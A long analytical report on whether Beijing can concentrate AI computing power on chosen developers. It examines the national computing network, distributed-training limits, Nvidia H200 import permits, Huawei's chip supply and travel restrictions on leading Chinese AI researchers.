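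A marketplace for spare chips is not enough to train a frontier model. Training requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so 500 spare chips in each of 100 cities are not equivalent to a single 50,000-chip machine. Developers could still use the marketplace for smaller work, such as fine-tuning and testing, and keep their own chips free for training.

A shared cluster is one very large machine that many users can book. The best-known example is in Zhengzhou, in central China. In September, *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (People's Daily, 2026) described a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips there, built by the server maker Sugon and serving 26 fields, including new materials and drug discovery. Six weeks earlier, the NDRC had said that 60,000 chips were running there, according to *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (Liu, 2026). A developer that booked the whole cluster for a few months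 could train a large model on it.

In the most ambitious form of pooling, several data centres train one model simultaneously, which would let a developer use more chips than any single site holds. Only this approach or a shared cluster could create a single national frontier developer.

### From cheap electricity to a national network

"East Data, West Computing" began as a way to use land and power in the west. The NDRC launched the programme on February 17, 2022, with eight hub regions and ten clusters of data centres. Three of the hubs are around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities near Hong Kong, and the other five are inland. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian research institute, compares the programme with earlier projects that moved water, gas and electricity across the country.

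Locating computing centres inland can save a lot of money. Inner Mongolia sells renewable electricity for about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and its climate cools the machines naturally for nearly ten months a year, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). A China Mobile manager quoted in Xinhua's *织就算力经纬 赋能未来发展* (2026) said a computing park on the edge of the Tengger Desert saves 100 million yuan a year compared with the east coast.

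Connecting the centres has been harder than building them. In May 2025 MIIT published a plan to link them, according to CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*. The ministry aimed to have common standards and a way of identifying each computing resource by 2026. By 2028 it aimed to have a network that could detect free capacity in real time and let users draw on it, whoever owned the machines.

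Many of the standards are still in draft. SESEC's *China’s National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists 12 that officials initiated in January 2026. They cover monitoring, billing, security and matching buyers with sellers. One sets technical requirements for pooling AI computing resources. On April 15, more than 60 experts reviewed drafts of that standard and another on network connections. China Mobile's research institute and Jiangsu Future Network Group led the drafting. Common rules matter because a program written for one company's chips often won't run on another's. It is unclear from SESEC's summary whether the pooling standard would cover a single training run across several sites.

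Also in April, the Party's Politburo made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, communications, urban pipelines and logistics. In September MIIT announced coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The ministry had also approved 17 regional nodes for exchanging work between systems, and more than 70 transmission channels connected the hubs with major regions.

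Monitoring shows officials how much capacity a centre has and how busy it is, but it does not move work. In June the NDRC said the technology and arrangements for both monitoring and dispatch still needed breakthroughs, the state news site 中国网 reported in *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). In a plan for communications networks five months later, MIIT, the CAC and the NDRC were still calling for a unified national platform for both tasks, 第一财经 reported on November 26.

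### How much capacity China has

China's AI data centres had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, and MIIT wants 9,800 by 2030. One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, delivers about a thousandth of an EFLOPS at the 16-bit precision often used in training. If officials count at that precision, the June total equals about 2.2 million H100s. The announcements do not specify the precision, and most chips are much faster at lower precision, so the total could equal far fewer H100s.

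By the end of March, more than 80 percent of the capacity was in the eight hub regions, but much of it is outside the far west. Hebei, the province around Beijing, had 556 EFLOPS by mid-year, the most in the country and about a quarter of the national total, according to 第一财经. The Hebei city of Langfang, an hour's drive from the capital, has 36 data centres that serve companies such as Huawei and JD.com, as Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports.

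The monitoring described as nationwide also covers only part of the country's computing capacity. In the spring, a test platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, covered 1,370 EFLOPS, or about 72 percent of the national total at the time. By September the share was just over 60 percent. The spring figure equals 63 percent of the June total, so the platform may have added little capacity while new data centres opened outside it.

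National figures for how much of this capacity is in use are harder to find. Hanso cites a May 2025 finding by a Beijing industry association that companies were using only 34 to 41 percent of the racks in three western clusters, Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei, against a government target of 60 percent for 2023. Actual use may have been even lower, because the machines in an occupied rack can sit idle. Demand has grown enormously since the finding, so the figures are probably out of date. A Sugon executive told Xinhua that scheduling work across centres had raised utilisation from below 50 percent to full load. Sugon sells the scheduling system, and the article gives no figure for how long the machines stayed at full load.

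Some of the capacity was idle because local officials had built data centres to collect subsidies, without having customers for them. Zhongwei now rewards builders only once they have found clients and installed equipment. Hanso also describes programs written for graphics chips being sent to centres that had only ordinary processors. A private long-distance line that carries one gigabit a second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be three-quarters of the total cost of a job. Sending 2 terabytes over it takes almost four and a half hours.

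### Who owns the machines

State companies, above all the three telecom carriers, probably have the largest role in the hubs, according to Chinese analysts cited by Hanso. Private companies are also large investors. Hanso's list includes Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, along with several state banks and Amazon's cloud business. In Inner Mongolia, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had together invested more than 200 billion yuan by mid-2026.

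Recent spending suggests the private share is growing. China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of 2026, according to CCTV's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026). Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter was 52.8 billion yuan, mostly for data centres and chips. Alibaba's computing investment rose 75 percent in the same quarter and Baidu's rose 201 percent.

China's total capacity is a poor measure of how much computing power the state could give a favoured developer. A chip in Alibaba's data centre counts towards that total, and officials may monitor it, but Alibaba still decides who uses it.

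### The 2-trillion-yuan plan

A government plan could change this balance. Citing anonymous sources, Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported on June 9 that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a blueprint to spend around 2 trillion yuan over five years on connected data centres, most of them run by state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) adds that the centres would form a single grid by 2028. Most of the money would come from government debt, including very long-term special bonds, and from state funds for strategic industries, with bank loans and private capital covering the rest.

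Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80 percent of the technology. According to Quartz, this quota covers hardware and software, including AI chips. It would guarantee sales for Huawei and other domestic suppliers, but it could deter frontier developers, who would have to adapt their Nvidia-based software to Chinese chips before training models at these centres.

The consultancy Omdia, cited in RCR Wireless' *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem*, expects the plan to give the carriers a more central role in Chinese AI. China Mobile would be running machines that rival laboratories need while holding small stakes in two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Those stakes would give it a reason to offer the two companies good terms, but it would also want to fill its data centres with any paying customer.

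In *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), the consultancy Trivium China traced the figure to January 2025, when officials launching guidelines on data infrastructure projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. The two figures may not cover the same things, since the 2025 projection was for total investment, whereas the plan reported in June excludes private spending by Alibaba and Tencent.

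Officials have since given other totals, which are easy to confuse:

| Amount | Period | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Five years | State-led network of AI data centres | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) | 2026–2030 | New direct investment in the computing network, mostly by companies | Unnamed institutions, cited by the NDRC |
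| 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) | Cumulative to the end of 2030 | Information infrastructure | MIIT's plan for the communications industry |
| $725 billion | 2026 | AI spending by US companies | The Next Web |

If spending were spread evenly, the 2-trillion-yuan plan would cost about $59 billion a year, or 8 percent of what American companies are spending in 2026. The 4-trillion-yuan estimate would be about 16 percent. Data centres cost less to build in China, so the difference in capacity would be smaller than the difference in spending. The plan would be large by Chinese standards, but Tencent alone would spend more than half of the plan's annual cost if it kept up its second-quarter spending for a year.

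Nine days after Bloomberg's report, the NDRC said that market forces would play a decisive role in developing the network and that it would limit itself to coordination and policy guidance (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*). At a briefing on July 31, it repeated that computing depended mainly on investment by enterprises and said this left enormous room for private capital (Xinhua, 2026, *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan*). It also warned against a headlong rush to build (Securities Times, 2026, *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号*).

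These statements contradict Bloomberg's account less clearly than they seem to. China Mobile is a state-owned enterprise, so "enterprise investment" includes money that the state controls. The NDRC was also discussing who would build the network, not who would get to use it if chips ran short.

There is no sign that Beijing has formally adopted the plan in the form Bloomberg described. Bloomberg's sources cautioned that the plan was at an early stage and its details could change. In July the NDRC was still preparing plans for each of the six networks. An October plan for national informatisation included a promise to speed up the computing network, according to 第一财经, and an implementation plan for the communications network followed in November. Neither document is known to contain the 2-trillion-yuan budget or the 80 percent quota, though the quota may still influence purchases informally.

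### Training one model in several cities

Money and standards can connect data centres, but training one model across them also poses a physical problem. A developer with two sites could put a full copy of the model in each. Each site would process different text and calculate how to change the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. The sites would then exchange and average these changes, and update both copies before continuing. Each round is called a step, and training a large model takes many thousands of steps.

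A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes for each, produces 2 terabytes of changes, or 16,000 gigabits. Over a line that carries 400 gigabits a second, each exchange takes:

16,000 ÷ 400 = 40 seconds

Distance adds very little delay. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so 2,000 kilometres of fibre adds about 10 milliseconds each way. The NDRC reports delays of less than 20 milliseconds between the hubs, which is already close to the physical limit for the longer routes. More fibre capacity would therefore help this kind of training much more than faster routes.

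Suppose a step takes 10 seconds of calculation. If the sites stop to exchange changes after every step, the chips work for 10 seconds and wait for 40, so they are busy 20 percent of the time. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 112 seconds for each exchange.

Distance would become a problem if the developer split the model itself between cities. If the sites had to exchange results at every layer of a 100-layer model, data would cross the country 100 times to process each batch of text and another 100 times to calculate the corrections to the model. The distance alone would add 2 seconds to every batch, on top of the time needed to send the data. Developers would normally keep this traffic inside one building.

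The sites can spend less time waiting by exchanging changes less often. Each one trains alone for many steps and sends only the combined result. They can also add more lines or compress the changes, for example by storing each in 4 bits instead of 16. The table shows how long two sites would have to train between exchanges to keep their chips busy 98 percent of the time, assuming the chips stop calculating while data is moving.

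| Model and connection | Time for one exchange | Training needed between exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, one 400-gigabit line | 40 seconds | 33 minutes |
| The same, with changes compressed to 4 bits | 10 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, ten lines, no compression | 4 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 10 billion parameters, one line, no compression | 0.4 seconds | 20 seconds |

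At 10 seconds a step, 33 minutes is almost 200 steps. The two copies grow different during that time because they are trained on different text, and averaging them may lose some of what each has learned. Compression also discards detail. The model can therefore learn more slowly than it would in one data centre, even when the chips are busy almost all the time. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by sending data while the next calculation runs, but each site then works with slightly outdated information.

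A network assembled from existing centres also has to combine chips from different makers and generations. If two sites are given equal work and one is half as fast, the faster site is idle half the time. Giving the slower site less work fixes the timing, but engineers still have to make sure that the different chips produce compatible results.

### The 98 percent claim

China's Future Network Test Facility went into operation on December 3, 2025, according to *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network*, a blog post by Introl, a company that sells data-centre services. The network reportedly connects computing centres across about 2,000 kilometres and achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre.

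The 98 percent figure is physically possible. As the table shows, a 10-billion-parameter model could reach it by exchanging changes every 20 seconds over one line, and a trillion-parameter model could do so with many lines or with long gaps between exchanges. But Introl took the number from a news site and gives no model size, chip count, line speed or exchange interval. It also does not define efficiency, which could mean how busy the chips were, how fast data moved or how quickly a model learned.

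The most useful test would be to train the same large model twice, once across several cities and once in a single building with the same number of chips, and compare how long each run takes to reach the same quality. Without such a result, the 98 percent figure is weak evidence that China can train a frontier model using computing centres spread across the country.

Beijing is nonetheless working on the necessary connections. The November communications plan promotes "wide-area remote direct memory access", which lets one computer read and write another's memory over long distances without involving its main processor. Data centres already use a short-range version internally. The long-range version would help with distributed training, but it would also speed up ordinary transfers between centres, so the plan does not prove that officials want one giant training run.

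Frontier developers may not need to train models across distant sites, because single sites are growing quickly. DeepSeek trained V3 with 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. If the 60,000 chips in Zhengzhou were as fast and worked together perfectly, they could do the same amount of calculation in about two days. Even at a tenth of that speed, they would finish in less than three weeks. Today's frontier models need much more computing, but the comparison suggests that a large public cluster could be useful to a frontier developer without long-distance training.

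An even larger site opened in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, in 2026. 第一财经 reports that it can run a million chips in parallel and has 160 megawatts of power. That is 160 watts per chip, far less than a leading training chip uses, so a million is probably the design's maximum, not the number installed. The power supply would support closer to 100,000 high-end chips.

### Vouchers and public clusters

Local governments mostly help developers rent computing power rather than giving them machines. With a compute voucher, a company rents time from a data centre and the city pays part of the bill. The voucher can cover training a model or running a finished one, depending on the city's rules.

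The voucher amounts are small by frontier standards. Even Shenzhen's yearly cap of 500 million yuan is less than 1 percent of what Tencent spent on capital investment in one quarter. If each voucher covered half the bill, the highest share MERICS found, the city's entire scheme would support 1 billion yuan of computing a year. That could sustain many small companies, but a frontier developer would need to get most of its chips elsewhere.

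National programmes also focus on smaller users. MIIT's research academy told China Daily that the government was trying out "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" for small and medium-sized firms. By September, the national marketplace had more than 10,000 business users, with over 200 providers and 2,000 products for sale. In Hubei province, China Mobile's subsidiary collects idle capacity from other owners and offers it to AI start-ups that cannot afford their own machines.

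Public laboratories have given some developers more direct help. An earlier MERICS study, *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, found that Peng Cheng Laboratory's infrastructure helped Huawei develop its early Pangu models. The laboratory also worked with Baidu on a method for collaborative model training in the cloud and built its own model, PengCheng Mind. Pangu is the closest known case of a leading company's model family benefiting from computing power that later became part of the national programme. This help came from one state laboratory, however, and does not show that data centres across the country trained Pangu together.

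No current frontier model is publicly known to have been trained on the national network as a pooled system. Hanso writes that the programme supports DeepSeek's training, but the evidence is a February 2025 notice from the city of Wuhu about launching DeepSeek's model in its data centres. DeepSeek had released R1 a month earlier. Running a finished model there would have given local users faster access, but could not have helped to train it. Developers do not always disclose where they train, so some may have rented machines in the hub regions as ordinary customers.

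### Who goes first when chips run short

The network's present design lowers costs for many users. It lists spare capacity and offers small firms cheaper access, while leaving most machines under the control of the companies that bought them. A start-up that can rent 1,000 chips for a month may be able to test a new method without first persuading an investor to pay for a data centre. Few newcomers, however, will be able to afford a frontier training run.

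Some Chinese experts have wanted the state to concentrate computing power instead. In 2024 Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a delegate to China's top political advisory body, complained that the "battle of a hundred models" had spread resources too thinly and delayed "sovereign-level" foundation models. He wanted the state to organise teams as it had for the nuclear weapons and satellite programmes. The case for this is stronger when chips are scarce, but officials would have to choose the right team in advance, and they did not choose DeepSeek before its breakthrough.

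To follow Zhang's advice, Beijing would need someone with the authority to decide whose job runs first, and no one seems to have that authority yet. A manager of China Mobile's scheduling platform told People's Daily that the country still had to work out whether it needed a single dispatcher and how data-centre owners would share the proceeds. If chips are allocated by price, the best-funded developers, which now include DeepSeek, can outbid the others for large blocks of them. Officials could instead control the allocation themselves, which would let them reserve the Zhengzhou cluster for one laboratory and make the rest wait.

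The second possibility would require little new construction. An instruction to the operator of a large public cluster might be enough, and outsiders might not hear of it for months. Officials would find it much harder to take over the chips of Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance, which need them for their own models and paying customers. A Chinese dispatcher would also have no direct control over machines that developers rent abroad.

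## Who is allowed to buy advanced chips

Beijing has far more control over chips that have to enter China. Washington keeps Nvidia's newest processors out of the country, but in December 2025 it agreed to allow sales of the H200, an older chip that is still better for training large models than anything made in China. A Chinese firm also needs its own government's permission to import H200s, and few have received it.

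The state can pick winners more directly with import permits than with subsidies. A start-up that misses out on a subsidy can seek the same money from investors, but investors cannot give it an import permit, so its alternative is the unofficial market. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a source cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

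If a firm with a permit paid the earlier price of about 2 million yuan a server, it would save 5 billion yuan on 10,000 chips (1,250 servers) compared with a rival that bought unofficially. That is ten times Shenzhen's yearly cap on computing vouchers. The rival might not find that many servers at any price, since Reuters' sources said only small quantities had come in through intermediaries.

### How a firm gets permission

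Most information about the approval process comes from anonymous sources. A firm tells officials how many H200s it needs and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). MIIT and MOFCOM review the request, and the NDRC sets the conditions. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says the NDRC decides on server orders case by case. Customs officers can stop chips that arrive without approval.

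The buyer also needs US clearance. By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. The Chinese and US governments decide separately, so a firm can import only as many chips as the stricter one allows.

### From approval to delivery

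Chinese firms had ordered more than 2 million H200s by the end of 2025, far more than Nvidia had in stock. Chinese officials asked companies to suspend their purchase plans, and a week later told some that the government would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university laboratories, The Information reported.

China had softened its position by late January. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could buy more than 400,000 chips in total. DeepSeek also received approval, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek reportedly gets China's approval to buy NVIDIA's H200 AI chips*. But officials were still working out the conditions for all four companies. One source told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive and customers were not yet turning them into orders.

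In March, Reuters reported that Nvidia had Beijing's approval to sell H200 chips in China, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said the same on television, according to The Standard's *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*. Two months later, Nvidia still had no revenue from those sales, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said she did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports.

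On July 8, The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the matter, that China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a limited number of H200s but had not yet given local companies permission. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that permission might come soon, and the total could be below 200,000 chips. This seems to contradict the January reports, but the approvals reported then were probably permission in principle, which firms could not use until officials settled the conditions.

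The US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on July 14 that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

The first large deliveries came in August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips in the preceding weeks, and that a few other technology firms could soon get similar shipments. One of Reuters' sources said that several major internet companies, which the source did not name, had each obtained about 10,000 by early November.

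On November 17 Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the US-approved chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Two days later the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War lists as Chinese military companies.

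The totals in these accounts differ so much because they count chips at different stages:

| Stage | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms' H200 orders by the end of 2025 | More than 2 million | The Standard |
| Nvidia and AMD chips in US licence applications | 3.4 million | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Nvidia and AMD chips approved by the US | More than 879,000 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
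| Beijing's approvals for three firms, January 2026 | More than 400,000 | The Standard |
| Beijing's possible limit for all firms, July | Fewer than 200,000 | The Straits Times |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| H200s delivered to the mainland by early November | About 10,000 each for several firms | AsiaOne |

The United States limited each buyer to 75,000 chips, according to The Decoder, or 100,000, according to TechRepublic. Even at the higher limit, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could import only 300,000 in total, so Beijing approved more chips in January than the United States would let them buy. Ten firms could buy a total of 750,000 chips under the lower limit or 1 million under the higher one. The committee's figure of 879,000 falls between these totals, although it includes AMD's chips.

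Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If it charged $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 H200s, or eight allotments of 10,000. Some of those chips may have stayed in Hong Kong, so fewer may have reached the mainland.

At the same price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales that quarter. They are probably unsold stock. If so, Nvidia's decision to stop shipping leaves Beijing with few H200s to distribute, whatever it decides about permits.

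### What the conditions mean for smaller firms

The terms reported in July cover both how many H200s firms get and how they use them. Firms may use the chips only for training and must run their finished models on Chinese processors, according to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026). They may process only public data on the H200s, not sensitive material such as information about Chinese customers.

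The first rule is a small burden for a large platform. ByteDance, for example, needs enormous numbers of chips to answer Doubao's users, so it has plenty of work for Chinese processors. The data rule affects platforms more than start-ups because platforms hold far more private data they might want to train on.

Officials have also discussed capping the Nvidia hardware a company can buy relative to its existing and planned purchases of Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed*. It is not known whether Beijing adopted a ratio. If the ratio were one to one, a firm that wanted 10,000 H200s would also have to buy 10,000 Chinese chips. ByteDance could use all the Chinese chips for Doubao, but StepFun, which has far fewer users, might have to leave many idle or rent them out. Such a rule could therefore favour the largest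 buyers even if it did not name any company.

TechRepublic reports that Beijing has also told firms to keep most of their US-licensed chips in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. Engineers on the mainland can use them remotely. But Hong Kong's data centres have a capacity of only about 581 megawatts. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would need 420 megawatts, or 72 percent of that capacity, not counting cooling. The city would need to build many more data centres to run most of the chips.

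DeepSeek is the only start-up named in the January and July reports. It may not have received any chips, since the August reports named only ByteDance and Tencent. Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun may be among the firms that joined a queue in January, but Reuters could not establish how Beijing decides who is eligible.

A start-up without a permit might be able to rent H200s from Alibaba or Tencent, if the conditions allow it, but it would then depend more on those companies. Many Chinese developers have trained models in data centres abroad, but new American rules forbid such centres from using advanced US chips to serve Chinese clients, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). Losing that option makes Beijing's permission to buy chips more valuable.

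Chinese chips are the remaining option. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* describes domestic suppliers attracting smaller companies with less acute computing needs. Chinese chips may suit a company that fine-tunes small models for hospitals, but Moonshot trains models with trillions of parameters and needs the same kind of hardware as Alibaba.

### What 10,000 H200s can train

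An allotment of 10,000 H200s is enough to pre-train a model near today's frontier, though slowly. This estimate assumes a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, the size of Qwen4-Max. Models this large usually activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate assumes 100 billion. It also assumes 40 trillion training tokens, somewhat more than Baidu used for its latest base model.

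Training takes about six calculations for each active parameter and each token:

6 × 100 billion × 40 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations

An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at 16-bit precision. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 percent of that speed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second

Dividing the first result by the second gives 6 million seconds, or about 69 days. With the 75,000 chips that the US government would allow, the same run would take just over nine days if the chips worked together equally well.

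The 69 days cover only one successful run. Developers also need chips for experiments, failed runs and later training. Pre-training a larger model with 300 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens would take about 17 months with 10,000 H200s, and rivals would probably have replaced their own models several times by then.

An allotment of 10,000 H200s is worth more to a start-up that depends on rented machines than to ByteDance, which already has a large stock of chips. The start-up could use them to train a new base model without renting from a competitor.

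### Huawei and China's own chips

Chinese chips are scarce too, and the state appears to influence who gets them. Press reports in late 2025 described officials intervening in how SMIC allocated its output to give priority to Huawei, which MERICS estimated already had access to up to 70 percent of that output. If the reports are right, the state has favoured one company more clearly in chips than in AI models. But it favoured Huawei as a chip designer, and Huawei sells many of its chips to other model developers.

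This gives Huawei some power over its competitors. Baidu designs its own AI chips and DeepSeek is reportedly developing one, but both need a factory to make them. At SMIC they would have to wait behind Huawei, which competes with Baidu in both chips and models. SMIC's investment in DeepSeek in October might help DeepSeek get capacity there, though no such promise is known.

In May 2026, nine domestic chips passed a security review. This may reassure buyers, especially since Beijing has cited cybersecurity as a reason for keeping American chips out. But the review does not increase the supply of chips, and designs that depend on SMIC still compete for the same production lines.

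Huawei could favor its own Pangu models by giving the Pangu team the newest chips first or delaying a competitor's order. Its engineers, who reportedly helped DeepSeek with training, might also learn about customers' plans through such work. If Yu Chengdong's explanation for Pangu's small size is right, Huawei seems to have put its customers first so far, though he had an interest in reassuring them.

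Huawei also has a commercial reason to treat other laboratories well, because every developer that adapts its software to Ascend chips makes them a more practical alternative to Nvidia's. That reason would weaken if customers had no other supplier. A laboratory with an H200 permit can train its models without Huawei's chips, so the firms without permits would suffer most if Huawei began to favour its own models.

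### Picking developers or protecting chipmakers

Beijing may be using its decisions on the H200 to choose a few companies to build frontier models. MERICS describes the policy as allowing "a few important AI players" to buy the chips. The training-only rule fits that aim. DeepSeek's inclusion is also hard to explain by purchase volume, because it buys far fewer chips than Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent.

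Beijing's controls on chip purchases could also be meant to protect Chinese chipmakers, and favour large buyers only as a side effect. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said Beijing was blocking purchases to protect its chipmakers, though he had an interest in blaming Beijing for the failure of a deal that Washington had approved. Trivium China argues that officials are letting in "just enough" chips for Chinese laboratories to keep training models, while domestic suppliers keep the market for chips that run them. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) similarly saw the imports as temporary relief for a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

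Protecting chipmakers explains more of the record than an effort to create one or two champions. About 600,000 chips sat in Hong Kong while the supposed favourites struggled to find computing power. A government set on creating champions would probably have let them have more, and would have had little reason to give ByteDance and Tencent equal shares. But protecting chipmakers does not explain why DeepSeek was on the list and, as far as the reports show, the other start-ups were not. Officials probably decide how many chips to let in based on their desire to help Huawei and its peers, while their views of which developers matter most affect who gets them.

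Large companies would have an advantage even without help from Beijing. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US rules. The combined list price is more than $35 billion, which is over twice what DeepSeek raised in October and more than any Chinese start-up could afford.

If Beijing is rationing foreign chips mainly to protect Chinese chipmakers, permits to buy them should matter less as Huawei's products improve and become plentiful. If it wants to choose among model developers, it could ration Huawei's chips in the same way, and the firms left out would remain short of chips.

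A list of refused applications would help show whether the state is selecting particular firms or the chips are going to those with the most buying power. If Moonshot applied for 10,000 chips, agreed to the same conditions as Tencent and was refused, that would be strong evidence of selection. If JD.com received a similar allotment despite not being a leading model developer, buying power would be the better explanation. It would also help to know whether firms that buy more Chinese chips receive more H200s, and whether approved firms may rent theirs to competitors. A ban on renting would keep the benefit with the approved firms without helping Chinese chipmakers any more than the import limit already does.

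## Travel limits on leading researchers

A laboratory short of chips can rent them from another company, but people who know how to train a frontier model are much more difficult to replace. Since early 2025, Chinese officials and at least one employer have made it harder for some of these people to go abroad. The government has published only one of the measures in the table. The others are known only from anonymous sources, and the date given for each is that of the first press report.

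| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2025 | Authorities warn leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travel to the United States | Reported |
| March 14, 2025 | DeepSeek limits foreign travel by some research staff, and its parent company holds passports | Reported |
| May 26, 2026 | Top AI staff at private firms need official approval to go abroad | Reported |
| September 15, 2026 | The State Council's new exit and entry rules take effect | Official |
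| September 28, 2026 | Some spouses and children need approval too | Reported |

### From DeepSeek to other private firms

The Wall Street Journal first reported the warning about the United States, and Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* gives the date of that report. According to The Decoder, officials feared that AI experts might leak sensitive information or that American companies might acquire valuable technology. The warning was advice, so a researcher who ignored it would not have broken any published rule.

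Two weeks later, *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (Osawa and Liu, 2025) cited three people familiar with the company who said its executives had recently stopped some model developers from travelling abroad freely. NDTV, summarising the same report, added that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was holding key employees' passports so that they could not leave without approval.

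Later accounts disagree about when the DeepSeek travel limits began and who imposed them. In May 2026, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* placed their start "earlier this year". But the original report appeared on March 14, 2025, so the limits probably began in February or early March of that year, soon after the release of R1. That report attributed them to company executives, while Asia Business Daily later wrote that the government itself confiscated the passports.

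It is still unconfirmed whether those executives were acting on official orders. But two other people told The Information that the government of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. Since officials were already this interested in DeepSeek's outside contacts, they may well have had a part in the passport decision.

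Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies were limiting foreign travel by people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek whose advanced AI work they considered strategically important. These people needed approval from the "relevant authorities" before going abroad. The limits applied to founders and executives as well as researchers, according to Information Age.

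On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement now covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. This was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether the requirement applied to the families of all restricted staff. 黃 (2026) summarises the report in Chinese in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*. Internetua's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) adds that, according to two of Bloomberg's sources, agencies had already informed several specialists. It also links Meta's purchase of Manus to official concern about losing technology and talent.

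The reports of May and September both come from Bloomberg, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Bans, approvals and passports in a safe

When the government imposes an exit ban, border officers turn the traveller back even if the passport and ticket are in order. A prior-approval rule requires someone to ask permission before travelling. If a researcher skips that step and no agency has issued a ban, border officers may have no instruction to stop the trip, though the researcher and the company could face trouble afterwards.

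An employer can stop an employee from travelling abroad by keeping their passport, without a government decision. The employee may then have no official decision to challenge, and has to persuade the company to return the passport or resign and then ask for it back.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, make a similar distinction in their guide to the September rules. They write that failing to get an employer's approval is generally an internal matter, whereas a restriction enforceable at the border requires a formal decision by a competent authority. They are discussing public officials, but the distinction matters as much for AI staff. The Next Web describes engineers surrendering their passports under arrangements presented sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. These engineers may not know whom to appeal to.

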